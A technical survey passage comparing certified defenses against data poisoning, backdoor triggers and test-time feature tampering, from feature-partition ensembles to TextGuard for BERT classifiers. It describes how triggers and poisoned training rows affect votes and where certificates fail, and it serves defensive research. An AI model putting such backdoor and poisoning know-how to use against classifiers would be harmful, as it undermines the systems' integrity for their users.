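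For masking on ImageNet, certified accuracy barely depends on the number of pixels in this range. With k = 1,000, fewer than 10% of the masks include any of five given pixels, so a lead of 20 percentage points over the runner-up is enough for a certificate, and most correct predictions have one. If the correct label only has to stay among the top three, certified accuracy at one pixel is 74.0% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it is 88.6% at one pixel and 78.0% at five, but staying in the top three is easier there because the dataset has only ten labels.

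### Separately trained classifiers compared with masked inputs

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested feature partition aggregation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. Weather has 128 columns and about three million training rows, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. Ames, which describes house sales, has 352 columns but only 2,637 training rows, and a predicted price must be within 15% of the true one. They compared the method with masked-input ensembles, using Jia and colleagues' improved certificate, 100,000 votes and α = 0.0001 for the ensembles.

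| Data | Masked inputs: best median radius (accuracy) | Separate classifiers, plain vote: best median radius | Separate classifiers, best voting rule: best median radius (accuracy) | Separate classifiers: accuracy at the masked ensemble's radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 (64.7%) | 11 | 13 (62.4%) | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 10 (93.1%) | 9 | 12 (87.2%) | 96.1% |
| Weather | 1 (75.2%) | 4 | 4 (76.1%) | 85.3% |
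| Ames | 1 (67.2%) | 3 | 3 (65.5%) | 84.6% |

The separate classifiers have a larger radius than the masked ensemble on all four datasets, even though their certificates also cover tampering with the training data and hold with certainty. They are also more accurate at the masked ensemble's best radius. The Weather ensemble in the last column has a median radius of 2.

On images, much of the advantage comes from the run-off, a two-round voting rule. With a plain vote, the separate classifiers are one pixel ahead of the masked-input ensembles on CIFAR-10 and one pixel behind on MNIST. The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. The masked-input ensembles had no run-off, so the comparison doesn't show which design would be better with the same voting rule.

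On the tables, the separate classifiers were boosted decision trees, while the masked-input ensemble had to use linear models. When Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran the separate design with linear models, its median radius was 3 on Weather at 76.2% accuracy and 2 on Ames at 66.6%, while the masked ensembles had a radius of 1 at similar accuracy. Trees therefore account for one feature of the advantage in median radius on each table, and the rest comes from the design. A single linear model must use the same weights whichever columns are visible, while separate models can each fit weights to their own columns. This restriction probably hurts the masked ensemble more on tables than on images, where its base classifier is a neural network.

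The median describes only one point on each curve. If the defender picks the best k or T for each number of changed features, the separate classifiers' largest lead in certified accuracy is 6.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 12.7 on MNIST, 21.9 on Weather and 17.4 on Ames. The two designs are nearly equal on MNIST when few pixels are changed. Against four changed pixels, for example, they certify 88.7% and 88.5% of the images.

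At large radii, the certified results are close to those of a trivial predictor. On Ames, a model that always outputs the median training price is right for 31.4% of the houses, and no change to the test features can affect it. The best ensemble of separate classifiers certifies 50.2% of the houses against three false columns but only 32.4% against seven, which is three more of the 293 test houses than the trivial predictor gets right. On Weather, both designs are within about two percentage points of the trivial predictor by ten false columns.

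### Running and training time

Hammoudeh and Lowd measured both designs on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The certification times are for the settings with the best median radius, and the training times are for settings chosen for large radii, so k and T differ between the two times in some rows.

| Data | Certify one prediction, masked | Certify one prediction, separate | Train, masked | Train, separate |
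|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4 s | 7.3 ms | 1.7 hours | 17.4 hours |
| MNIST | 0.68 s | 2.9 ms | 15 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Weather | 0.31 s | 0.10 ms | 87 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Ames | 0.38 s | 0.35 ms | 1 minute | under 1 s |

The separate classifiers certify predictions 235 to about 3,100 times faster because they cast at most 115 votes in these tests instead of 100,000. A defender could reduce this difference by drawing fewer masks. On MNIST, as calculated earlier, 1,000 votes often give the same radius as 10,000. With 1,000 votes, certifying an MNIST prediction would take about 7 ms, still more than twice as long as with separate classifiers.

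The 115 separate CIFAR-10 networks take about ten times as long to train as the single masked network, but they save 5.4 seconds per certified prediction, so they make up the extra training time after about 10,000 predictions. Because the networks are independent, a defender with enough machines could train them all in about nine minutes. On tabular data, the separate classifiers predict faster and also train faster, since decision trees don't need training on masked inputs.

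### Regular spacing and random splits

The image results above use the regular spacing of pixels described in the last section. With 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a plain vote, regular spacing certified 53.0% of the images against eight changed pixels, compared with 42.5% for a random split. The largest gap at any radius was 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. The benefit shrinks when each classifier has fewer pixels, and was at most 5.8 points with 115 classifiers on CIFAR-10. With 80 classifiers on MNIST, the random split did better against a single changed pixel, certifying 72.2% of the images compared with 68.0% for regular spacing.

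In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, giving each classifier a square block of pixels did much worse than a random split, so not every regular pattern helps. The spacing rule also fails when T, the number of classifiers, is a multiple of the image width. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, 32 classifiers would each get a single column of pixels.

The columns of a table usually have no meaningful order, so regular spacing has no consistent advantage for tabular data. Results depend more on which random split is drawn. With 11 classifiers on the Weather dataset, certified accuracy at four false columns averaged 42.5% over ten random splits, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The balanced overlapping design raised the average only to 44.2% but cut the standard deviation to 1.9 points.

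### Patches of different shapes

Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared the ensembles with defenses built for patches. The patches were a 5 × 5 square and all eight rectangles that contain 24 pixels, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Worst 24-pixel rectangle | Best 24-pixel rectangle | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, run-off | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
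| Separate classifiers, plain vote | 38.5% | 38.5% | 37.8% |
| Masked inputs, Jia and colleagues | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Masked inputs, Levine and Feizi | 29.0% | 29.0% | 28.2% |
| (De)randomized smoothing | 0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Interval bound propagation | not reported | not reported | 30.3% |

(De)randomized smoothing votes over vertical bands of the image, so its result depends almost entirely on the patch's width. With bands four columns wide, a patch one pixel wide and 24 high can affect 4 of the 32 votes. Turning the same patch on its side raises that to 27, which makes a certificate impossible and drops the defense from first place to last. BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura, is less sensitive to shape and does best on the square patch. Metzen and Yatsura supplied its figures privately because the code is not public. Interval bound propagation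 calculates, layer by layer, how far a patch could shift the values inside a single network.

The shape of the patch makes no difference to the ensembles that vote over scattered pixels, because they certify any 24 changed pixels, wherever they are. Against the thinnest rectangles, the run-off ensemble is 1.5 points behind BagCert. Its certificate also covers several patches at once and changes to the same pixels in the training images. With 25 pixels, that could be 1.25 million altered pixels across the 50,000 training images. Against the square, however, this generality leaves the run-off ensemble 19 points behind BagCert.

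Patch defenses have changed since this comparison. *MRCert* (2026) uses vision transformers, a newer type of network, and describes them as the state of the art for many of these defenses. One of the defenses it tests still votes over bands, each 19 pixels wide.

### Newer methods that do not vote

Voting over feature subsets is still in use, for example in Wang and Jia's 2026 experiments, but two newer methods certify predictions against a few changed pixels without voting.

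Box-NN, the classifier in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, represents each class by a set of boxes. Each box gives a permitted range for every pixel, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest box. Distance can be measured by counting the pixels outside their range. Changing one pixel changes that count by at most one, so a clear gap between the two nearest classes certifies the prediction. The paper reports better certified accuracy than the voting ensembles over a wide range of radii on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

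Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, instead verify ordinary networks directly. An attacker could choose from about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels in an MNIST image, too many to check one by one. Their program calculates a lower bound on the predicted label's lead for a large group of these sets. If the bound is too low to prove that the prediction holds, the program splits the group and tries again. At five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%.

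These percentages refer to candidate cases from a sample of about 100 images, so they aren't comparable with the certified accuracies above. The method is thousands of times slower per prediction than an ensemble of separate classifiers, and it covers only test-time attacks. But the network can use the whole image, so the defender doesn't lose accuracy by dividing up the features.

### The accuracy given up

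Lower accuracy is the main drawback of voting over feature subsets. Levine and Feizi's best settings reduce accuracy from 99.1% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 93.0% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 61.0% on ImageNet. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, a single undefended model trained on all the features was correct for 99.6% of MNIST images, 95.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 92.6% of Weather rows and 88.1% of Ames houses. The next table shows how the accuracy of their image ensembles falls as the median radius grows.

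| Median radius | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, masked | MNIST, separate | MNIST, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 99.5% | not tested |
| 4 | 86.2% | 84.1% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| 7 | 81.4% | 78.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 64.7% | 96.1% | 93.1% |

On MNIST, an ensemble of separate classifiers with a median radius of 2 is almost as accurate as the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with the same median radius is 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that separate classifiers are more accurate than a masked ensemble at equal radius, but they compared the two at the masked ensemble's largest radius. In the table, the masked ensemble is slightly more accurate at smaller radii on MNIST.

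On the tabular datasets, five separate classifiers reach 85.3% accuracy on Weather with a median radius of 2, and 84.6% on Ames with a median radius of 1. The settings with the largest radii lose much more accuracy, about 16 points on Weather and 23 on Ames. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble with a median radius of 13 mislabels 38% of clean images, compared with 5% for the undefended network, so the defender loses accuracy even when no one attacks.

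## What do certificates based on noise or on subsets of training examples cover instead?

The guarantees for the ensembles in the last section hold as long as an attacker falsifies no more than a certain number of columns. Other certified defenses have guarantees that depend on the number of bad rows, the number of changed values or the total size of the changes. These defenses divide the training examples among classifiers, train on random samples of them, or add random noise to the data before training.

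### Bad rows and bad columns

Suppose a training table has five hourly rows and five sensor columns. Attacker R replaces all of row 3, while attacker C falsifies the vibration reading in every row.

| | Vibration | Pressure | Temperature | Speed | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | C | | | | |
| Row 2 | C | | | | |
| Row 3 | R, C | R | R | R | R |
| Row 4 | C | | | | |
| Row 5 | C | | | | |

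One defender trains five classifiers on one row each, and another trains five on one column each. (In practice each classifier would get many rows or several columns.) Attacker R can affect one vote in the first ensemble and all five in the second, and the reverse is true for attacker C. A unanimous prediction survives the loss of one vote but not of all five.

Neither kind of certificate implies the other. A row certificate that allows for 100 bad rows out of 8,760 covers false readings from a vibration sensor only if they appear in at most 100 rows. A column certificate that allows for two bad columns covers a false row only if its false values are in at most two columns and its label is correct. Row certificates need no separate method for false labels, because they already allow for any change to a row, including its label.

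But a trigger in the new row still reaches every vote, so dividing the rows protects against poisoning but not, by itself, against backdoors.

### Dividing the rows or sampling them

Deep partition aggregation, Levine and Feizi's defense, divides the training examples among classifiers, and its certificate is measured in examples inserted or deleted. If the rule for assigning examples to classifiers depends on their content, replacing one example counts as two changes, because the replacement may go to a different classifier than the original.

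*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested this defense on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples and 2,351 features. An ensemble of 3,000 classifiers correctly labeled 79.1% of clean test programs and certified those labels against 600 modified training examples, or 0.1% of the total.

The certificate does not cover changes to the test input. In the same test, the attack changed up to three features in a piece of malware, and 33.9% of the altered malware passed as harmless with a valid certificate. Those certificates prove that an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes, so the changes to the malware alone were enough to fool it.

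Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of k training examples, called a bag. Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proved a certificate for it in 2021, and Rose and Oprea restate it in a form that will look familiar. If the attacker replaces m of the n examples, the share of bags that contain at least one bad example is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

This is the affected share Δ(r) with training examples in place of features, and the runner-up rule applies unchanged. If a bag can contain the same example more than once, the share is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

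In one set of tests on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Rose and Oprea use bags of 100 images. By this formula, even a unanimous vote withstands at most 414 replaced images, or 0.69% of the training set. The replacements can have any content and false labels, but the guarantee holds only if the test image has not been tampered with.

### Random changes to every value

Noise can also protect the test input. Wang and colleagues' 2020 defense treats training and prediction as one function and randomly changes the training features, training labels and test features. In their experiment, each value stays the same with probability 0.9. The certificate covers training and test changes jointly, and its radius counts each changed value separately. A sensor that is wrong in 100 training rows and in the test row therefore counts as 101 changes, compared with one if the defender counts columns.

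Wang and colleagues' 10,000 small networks classified MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with every pixel rounded to black or white. The ensemble certified 36% of the test images against two changed values. This is a weak result for two labels, because a program that always gives the more common digit is right at least half the time, and no attack can change its answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible in theory but has limited effectiveness.

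The radius is so small because of the noise level. If an attacker changes one pixel, its noisy version matches the original value 90% of the time before the attack and 10% after it. Because a worst-case classifier could base its vote on that pixel, a radius of 1 requires more than 94.4% of the votes, and a radius of 2 requires more than 99.38%. A radius of 3 would require more than 99.93%, slightly more than 10,000 unanimous votes can establish at the 99.9% confidence level used. More noise would lower these requirements, but the networks would also learn less.

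### Gaussian noise on the whole training set

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, limit the size of the changes instead of their number. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features of every training example, train a network on the noisy data, and repeat this with fresh noise, 1,000 times for MNIST. If the attacker adds a pattern of size ‖δᵢ‖ to example i, the prediction stays the same as long as

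√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_second))

Size here means Euclidean length, and Φ⁻¹ converts a vote share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the factory rescales its readings, uses σ = 1 and gets a vote of 90% to 10%, which makes the right-hand side 1.28. The attacker could then change one row by up to 1.28, 100 rows by 0.128 each, or all 8,760 rows by 0.014 each, without changing the prediction. When the changes are equal, the limit per row is 1.28 divided by the square root of the number of rows changed.

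The certificate in *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* guarantees that F(D′, x′) = F(D, x′), which is narrower than the title suggests. Both predictions are for the input with the trigger, which a clean model may also misclassify, as explained earlier. The certificate also doesn't cover false labels, because D has clean features but keeps whatever labels the attacker left. Weber and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also allows noise on the test input, but their experiments use the narrower form.

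Those experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST training images, or about 60. With a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1, the ensemble certified 23.5% of the triggered test images that had fooled an undefended network and classified 41.2% of them correctly. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 were 24.5% and 42.9%. Accuracy on clean MNIST images fell only from 92.7% to 92.6%. Activation clustering, which removes training examples with unusual internal activations but offers no proven guarantee, did better against this particular MNIST attack, with 64.3% correct.

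Networks trained on noisy images do poorly on images without noise, so Weber and colleagues give each network one fixed noise pattern, which they add to every test image. They generate the pattern from a hash of the trained network's file, so it counts as part of the network and the proof still applies. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

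The vote shares can also be calculated exactly for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, so the defender doesn't have to train thousands of models or allow for sampling error. On a spam email dataset with 57 features, this version certified 36.4% of the emails on which the one-feature attack had worked.

### Bagging plus random flips

BagFlip, a 2022 defense by the same three researchers as *PECAN*, combines bags with noise that randomly changes values. The attacker may alter up to s features in each of m training examples and may also put a trigger of limited size in the test input. Most bags contain few altered examples, and the noise weakens the effect of those few. If a bag contains c altered examples, the attacker has changed at most c × s values in the bag, plus those in the test input. The joint certificate averages the effect over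 all possible values of c.

BagFlip needs strong noise to produce good certificates. It can flip 20% of the pixels on MNIST, but according to Zhang and colleagues it can flip only 5% of the features on CIFAR-10 and EMBER before accuracy drops, and its certificates on those two datasets are poor. On MNIST, against an attacker who can change one feature per image, BagFlip certifies more images than a 1,200-classifier *PECAN* ensemble only when more than 0.42% of the training images, about 250, are poisoned. Preparing the lookup table for BagFlip's certificates took eight hours.

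### Checking each classifier against triggers

*PECAN* divides the training examples among n classifiers, as deep partition aggregation does, and adds no noise. It then runs a verification program on each trained classifier to try to prove that no allowed trigger in the test input could change that classifier's vote. If the proof fails, the classifier abstains.

A training certificate and a test-time certificate give a joint certificate here, though they generally don't, because the defender applies the test-time proof to each classifier separately. If the attacker didn't touch a classifier's training examples, that classifier is the same as it would be with clean training data. The test-time proof then shows that it gives the same label with and without the trigger, so its vote is the same as it would be with clean training data and a clean input.

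Let N₁ be the number of verified votes for the leading label, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of abstentions. The certified radius is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the leader loses ties and 0 otherwise. Suppose 25 classifiers cast 17 verified votes for "worn bearing" and 4 for "leak", and the other 4 abstain. The radius is 4, because four bad rows could leave 13 votes for "worn bearing" against at most 12 for "leak". Every abstention has to count as a possible vote for the rival.

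On EMBER, with 3,000 classifiers, *PECAN* certified and correctly labeled 42.4% of clean programs against 600 modified training examples and a three-feature trigger. Deep partition aggregation certified 79.1% against the same number of modified examples but no trigger. Part of the difference arises because *PECAN* trains its networks to be easier to verify. *PECAN* labeled 2.2% of malware with the trigger as harmless, compared with 67.2% for an undefended network, but it abstained on 68.4% of these files. Dividing the features worked better against this small, fixed trigger, labeling 0.7% of the malware as harmless and 76.4% of clean programs correctly.

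For images, the result depends on the size of the patch. Zhang and colleagues attacked an airplane-or-bird classifier with 8 × 8 patches in 0.2% of the training images. With a verifier designed for patches, *PECAN* reduced the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 0.9% and abstained on 77.3% of the triggered images. A defense that divides the features among its classifiers certified no images, because each classifier saw only four pixels. *PECAN* also did well on MNIST, but the setting used in that test made it identical to deep partition aggregation, so the test-time check contributed nothing.

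*PECAN* uses no random sampling in its votes or verification, so its certificates hold with certainty and the defender can reuse the classifiers for any number of inputs. But verification is slow for large networks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that certifying one small photograph with an ensemble of 100 ResNets, a common type of image network, would take 42 minutes.

The number of classifiers also limits how many modified training images a certificate can cover. With 1,200 classifiers, the limit on MNIST is 300 images, or 0.5% of the training set, which explains most of the crossover with BagFlip at 0.42%. With 3,000 classifiers, the limit rises to 1.25%, and the ensemble certified more images than BagFlip at every rate tested.

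### Four limits in one certificate

The defenses above each come with their own proof, and a new type of noise or attacker would need another one. Rose and Oprea provide a single procedure for building such proofs. They describe the attacker by four limits:

- the number of altered training examples, m
- how far the features of each altered example may move, ε_f
- how far its label may move, usually just whether it may change
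- how far the test input may move, ε_te

The attacker may replace training examples but not insert or delete them. The defender draws a bag of training examples, adds noise to their features and labels, adds noise to the test input, and trains a classifier. The defender repeats this many times and labels the test input by vote.

The proof needs to measure how differently these noisy inputs are distributed before and after the attack. An f-divergence is a number that does this for two probability distributions. Rose and Oprea mainly use a family called hockey-stick divergences. For β ≥ 1, the divergence is the largest value of

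P(A) − β × Q(A)

over all possible events A, where P is the probability after the attack and Q the probability before it. "The classifier votes for label y" is one such event. At β = 1, the divergence is therefore a limit on how much any label's vote share can rise or fall. For a masked-input ensemble this limit is Δ(r), and for bagging it is the share of bags with a bad example.

With masks or plain bags, a vote is either untouched or completely under the attacker's control, so the defender needs only β = 1. An attack on a noise-based defense slightly shifts the probability of every noisy input, so other values of β give additional limits and often a larger certified radius. A small optimization problem then finds the worst split of the votes that these limits allow among the leader, the runner-up and all other classes. The prediction is safe if the leader still comes first.

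To see how the limits combine, take a defense that Saxena and colleagues proposed in May 2026 and that Rose and Oprea derive again with their own method. It divides the rows among N classifiers and adds noise only to the test input. Suppose the attacker can corrupt the data of g classifiers, and the noise limits the trigger's effect on any other classifier's vote to t. The total effect is at most

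g/N + (1 − g/N) × t

With 25 classifiers, two of them corrupt, and t = 0.1, this comes to 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.1, or about 0.17. The attacker fully controls 8% of the votes and has a small influence on the rest.

With bagging there are far too many possible bags to treat one by one, but only the number of altered examples in a bag matters. If P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s altered examples, and h(s) limits the effect on such a bag, the total effect is at most

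P(0) × h(0) + P(1) × h(1) + … + P(k) × h(k)

For Gaussian noise, h(s) depends only on √(s × ε_f² + ε_te²) / σ, which is the distance between the clean and the attacked data in standard deviations of the noise.

The next table applies the sum to MNIST with β = 1, σ = 0.5 and bags of 100. In this case, 1% of the training images are altered and the test image has no trigger. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white.

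| Largest change to each altered image | Limit on the shift in any vote share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| unlimited | 0.63 |

The last line is the limit for plain bagging. A unanimous vote is safe if the limit is below 0.5, so for changes of size 1 or less, adding noise makes a certificate possible where bagging alone can't provide one. At size 2 the noise hardly helps. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in their MNIST experiments, where certificates for changes of size 2 were nearly the same as those for unlimited changes.

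A trigger is harder to certify against because it affects every vote, including those from bags with no altered images. If the attacker can also change the test image by 1, the value in the second line of the table rises from 0.48 to 0.81. The backdoor experiments on MNIST therefore use more noise, with σ at 0.75 or 1.

### Earlier certificates as special cases

The procedure gives exactly the certificate that Jia, Cao and Gong proved for bagging against replaced examples, and exactly the BagFlip certificate. It also gives the same certificate as RAB if the limit on the attacker applies to the total size of all changes, as Weber and colleagues assume.

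The match with BagFlip also shows that BagFlip's certificate may be loose, meaning that real classifiers might withstand larger attacks than it covers. Its proof allows for a classifier with access to the list of training examples drawn for its bag before noise was added, which real classifiers don't use. The sum above is loose for the same reason whenever noise makes it hard to tell which bag a noisy training set came from.

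The new procedure is also more flexible. BagFlip treats a label as one more feature, so the number of possible labels must equal the number of possible feature values, and both must be flipped at the same rate. It therefore can't certify against false labels when the pixels are black and white but the labels are ten digits. Rose and Oprea's version handles this case and computes certificates for small changes much faster.

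### What the combined defense achieves

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks per ensemble on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. They also used two-class versions of both datasets. Their 99.9% confidence level applies to the whole test set at once.

The combined defense improves most clearly on earlier work for images of the digits 1 and 7, against an attacker who can change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1 but can't change labels. RAB certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The combined defense certified over 45% of the test images when 2% of the training images (260 of 13,007) were poisoned. RAB trains every network on all 260 poisoned images. With bags of 100, each network trains on only two poisoned images on average, so far less noise is enough to hide the changes.

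As with the result of Wang and colleagues, 45% is less than a classifier would achieve on two digits by always giving the same answer. The comparison shows a large improvement over RAB, but the certificates are not yet useful at that poisoning rate.

Adding noise to the labels helped only on the two-class datasets. On the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set, about 455 images, further than plain bagging did. With ten classes, plain bagging did better. Rose and Oprea's explanation is that a noisy image still contains a lot of information across its many pixels, while the label is the network's only information about the correct class.

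The method allows many types of noise, but the type mattered less than expected. Gaussian noise was the best or close to the best in most tests without a trigger. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attacker's limit was on the sum of all changes to an image's pixels and fewer than 1.2% of the images were poisoned. Plain bagging was always more accurate when there was no attack. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand well how to balance smaller bags against more noise.

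### Choosing the noise level for each input

All these defenses apply the same amount of noise to every input. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cert-SSB* that this wastes robustness, because some inputs are much closer than others to the boundary where the classifier changes its answer. The classifier gets inputs near this boundary wrong unless the noise is small, but inputs further away can take more noise and so get a larger certified radius.

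They illustrate this with a RAB model trained on MNIST with σ = 1. For one test image, the certified radius peaked at about 1.5 with test noise of 0.8, and for another it peaked at about 1.3 with noise close to 0.9. A third image had a small radius at every noise level. Their method uses gradient ascent to search step by step for the best noise level for each example, then trains several models with the chosen levels and combines their predictions by vote. They report better certified results than earlier methods on several image datasets.

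Letting the noise level depend on the input makes the proof harder. RAB's formula compares two noise distributions with the same spread, so it no longer applies when a trigger could change the noise level as well as the input. Qiao and colleagues therefore store the certified region around each input. They adjust new regions so that they don't overlap with stored ones, and require the prediction to stay the same within each region. The certificate therefore depends on stored results from other inputs, while a RAB certificate can be computed for each input on its own.

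The training data raise a similar problem. The defender chooses the noise levels using data that the attacker may have altered, and clean data might have led to different levels. Applying RAB's formula to the training set requires assuming that clean data would have led to the same levels.

### Many rows and many columns at once

The table compares what the certificates cover.

| Defense | Limit on the training attack | False labels | Trigger in the test input | Holds with certainty |
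|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep partition aggregation | number of rows | yes | no | yes |
| Bagging | number of rows | yes | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues | number of values | yes | yes | no |
| RAB | total size of changes | no | no | no |
| BagFlip | rows, and values per row | in some cases | yes | no |
| *PECAN* | number of rows | yes | yes | yes |
| Rose and Oprea | rows, and size of change per row | yes | yes | no |

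Of these, Rose and Oprea's certificate best suits an attack that slightly alters many columns in many rows. It limits the size of the change to each row as a whole, however many columns are altered, and m can be as large as the entire training set, in which case every example in every bag is altered. For MNIST with bags of 100, σ = 0.5 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the formula certifies the prediction against changes of up to 0.08 in each of the 60,000 training images. Spread evenly over an image, a change of 0.08 is less than one step per pixel on the usual 255-step gray scale. RAB also covers such an attack, but it trains every network on all the images, so its limit at the same noise level and vote would be about 0.003 per image.

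Neither certificate covers a sensor that reports arbitrary values in every row. Rose and Oprea's four limits also don't describe an attacker who replaces some rows completely and slightly alters all the others, because the same size limit applies to every altered row.

A defense could in principle handle arbitrarily bad rows and arbitrarily bad columns together. Hammoudeh and Lowd's first extension for false labels gives each classifier its own rows as well as its own columns. If the assignment of a row depends only on its position, a completely false row would also affect at most one vote. The certified radius would then apply to the total number of bad rows and bad columns, but each classifier would have very little training data.

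## Do the guarantees carry over to text, graphs and language models?

The counting proofs assume a fixed list of features. Every row of the factory's table has readings from the same ten sensors, and every MNIST image has the same 784 pixels. But texts vary in length, and the nodes of a graph have no natural order. The defender therefore first has to decide what counts as a feature, and that choice determines which attacks the certificate covers.

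### Masking words at random

The simplest choice is to treat each position in a text as a feature and the word in that position as its value. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with RanMASK, a masked-input ensemble that hides most of the words in each copy of the text. The base classifiers are BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in hidden words, so they already have a symbol for a missing word.

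Because texts differ in length, RanMASK hides a fixed share of the words instead of showing a fixed number. The average news item in AG News, one of the test datasets, has 43 words, so hiding 90% of them leaves four for each vote. Changing five words then affects 40% of the votes, so the one-half rule requires more than 90% of the votes to agree. The certified radius can't exceed six words, because changing seven affects more than half of the votes.

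Replacing a word counts as one changed feature, whether the replacement is a synonym, a misspelling or an unrelated word. Earlier certificates for text covered only substitutions from a list of synonyms the defender knew in advance, but an attacker can use a different list.

The table shows results for AG News, which has four news topics, and SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labeled positive or negative.

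| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

News items contain many words that indicate the topic, while the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one or two. When 90% of the words are hidden, those one or two are usually hidden too, and the SST-2 classifier does no better than guessing.

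### A shortcut in the published radii

The radii in the table are not fully proven. Zeng and colleagues tighten the counting bound because the leading label can lose only votes that it has. If β is the share of the affected votes that go to the leading label, that label loses at most β × Δ(r) votes instead of Δ(r). This bound is valid if β is calculated for the worst set of words an attacker could change. But they estimated β for randomly chosen words, found that it was close to the label's overall vote share, and used that share in all their experiments.

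Suppose a review has ten words and each vote is based on two of them. Of the 45 possible pairs, 29 yield "positive", including all nine that contain the word "love". With β = 29/45, the formula gives a maximum loss of 5.8 votes when one word changes, which would leave "positive" with a majority. But an attacker who replaces "love" can flip all nine votes that include it, so "positive" loses 20 to 25.

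For the 43-word news item, the approximation lowers the agreement needed at r = 5 from about 90% to about 84%. Setting β to 1 restores the guarantee but gives smaller radii. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defense that also masks words, uses the same approximation and reports median radii of up to two words on AG News. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents.

Tests with real attacks can also overstate how robust these defenses are. TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms, reduced the accuracy of an undefended RoBERTa model on AG News to 15.8%, compared with 55.1% for RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden. But some of the apparent benefit of such defenses comes from the voting itself. TextFooler changes one word at a time and measures the effect on the model's output. When a defense hides few words, nearly all the masked copies get the same label, so a single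 change often has no visible effect and the attack stalls.

Zeng and colleagues tested BERT with only 5% of the words hidden. Accuracy under attack was 68.6% when the ensemble counted votes but 13.2% when it averaged the classifier's raw scores. With 90% of the words hidden, the gap was much smaller, at 51.9% versus 47.3%. Almost no text has a certified radius above zero at the 5% setting, so the certificate was a better warning of weakness than the attack results were.

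### Why inserting a word breaks the proof

RanMASK's certificate compares two texts of equal length, position by position. Inserting a word at the start of "the film is full of charm" shifts all six original words, and even the masked copies that hide the new word have seven positions instead of six. The proof relies on votes whose inputs are the same before and after the attack, and here there are none. Removing a word causes the same problem.

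The defense could instead delete the hidden words and close the gaps. If it keeps k words from both the original text and the text with one word inserted, the shortened copies that leave out the inserted word are exactly the shortened copies of the original. Inserting one word into a text of d words then affects only a share k/(d + 1) of the votes. *RS-Del* uses random deletion for this reason. The drawback is that the classifier can no longer see where words are missing.

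### Dividing the vocabulary among classifiers

RanMASK provides only a test-time certificate. A joint certificate needs separately trained classifiers, but dividing word positions among them wouldn't work, because an attacker can put the same trigger word in a different place in each text. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each word in the vocabulary as a feature, wherever it appears.

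TextGuard uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that depends only on a word's spelling, to assign each word to one of m groups. It splits each training text into m shorter texts, one for each group, and gives each the original label. It then trains one BERT classifier per group. To classify a new text, it splits the text the same way and takes a majority vote of the classifiers.

If the trigger is the meaningless word "cf", it always goes to the same group, no matter where or how often the attacker inserts it. Only that group's classifier can learn the trigger in training or receive it as input from a new text. TextGuard also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order, so rearranging a sentence doesn't help an attacker.

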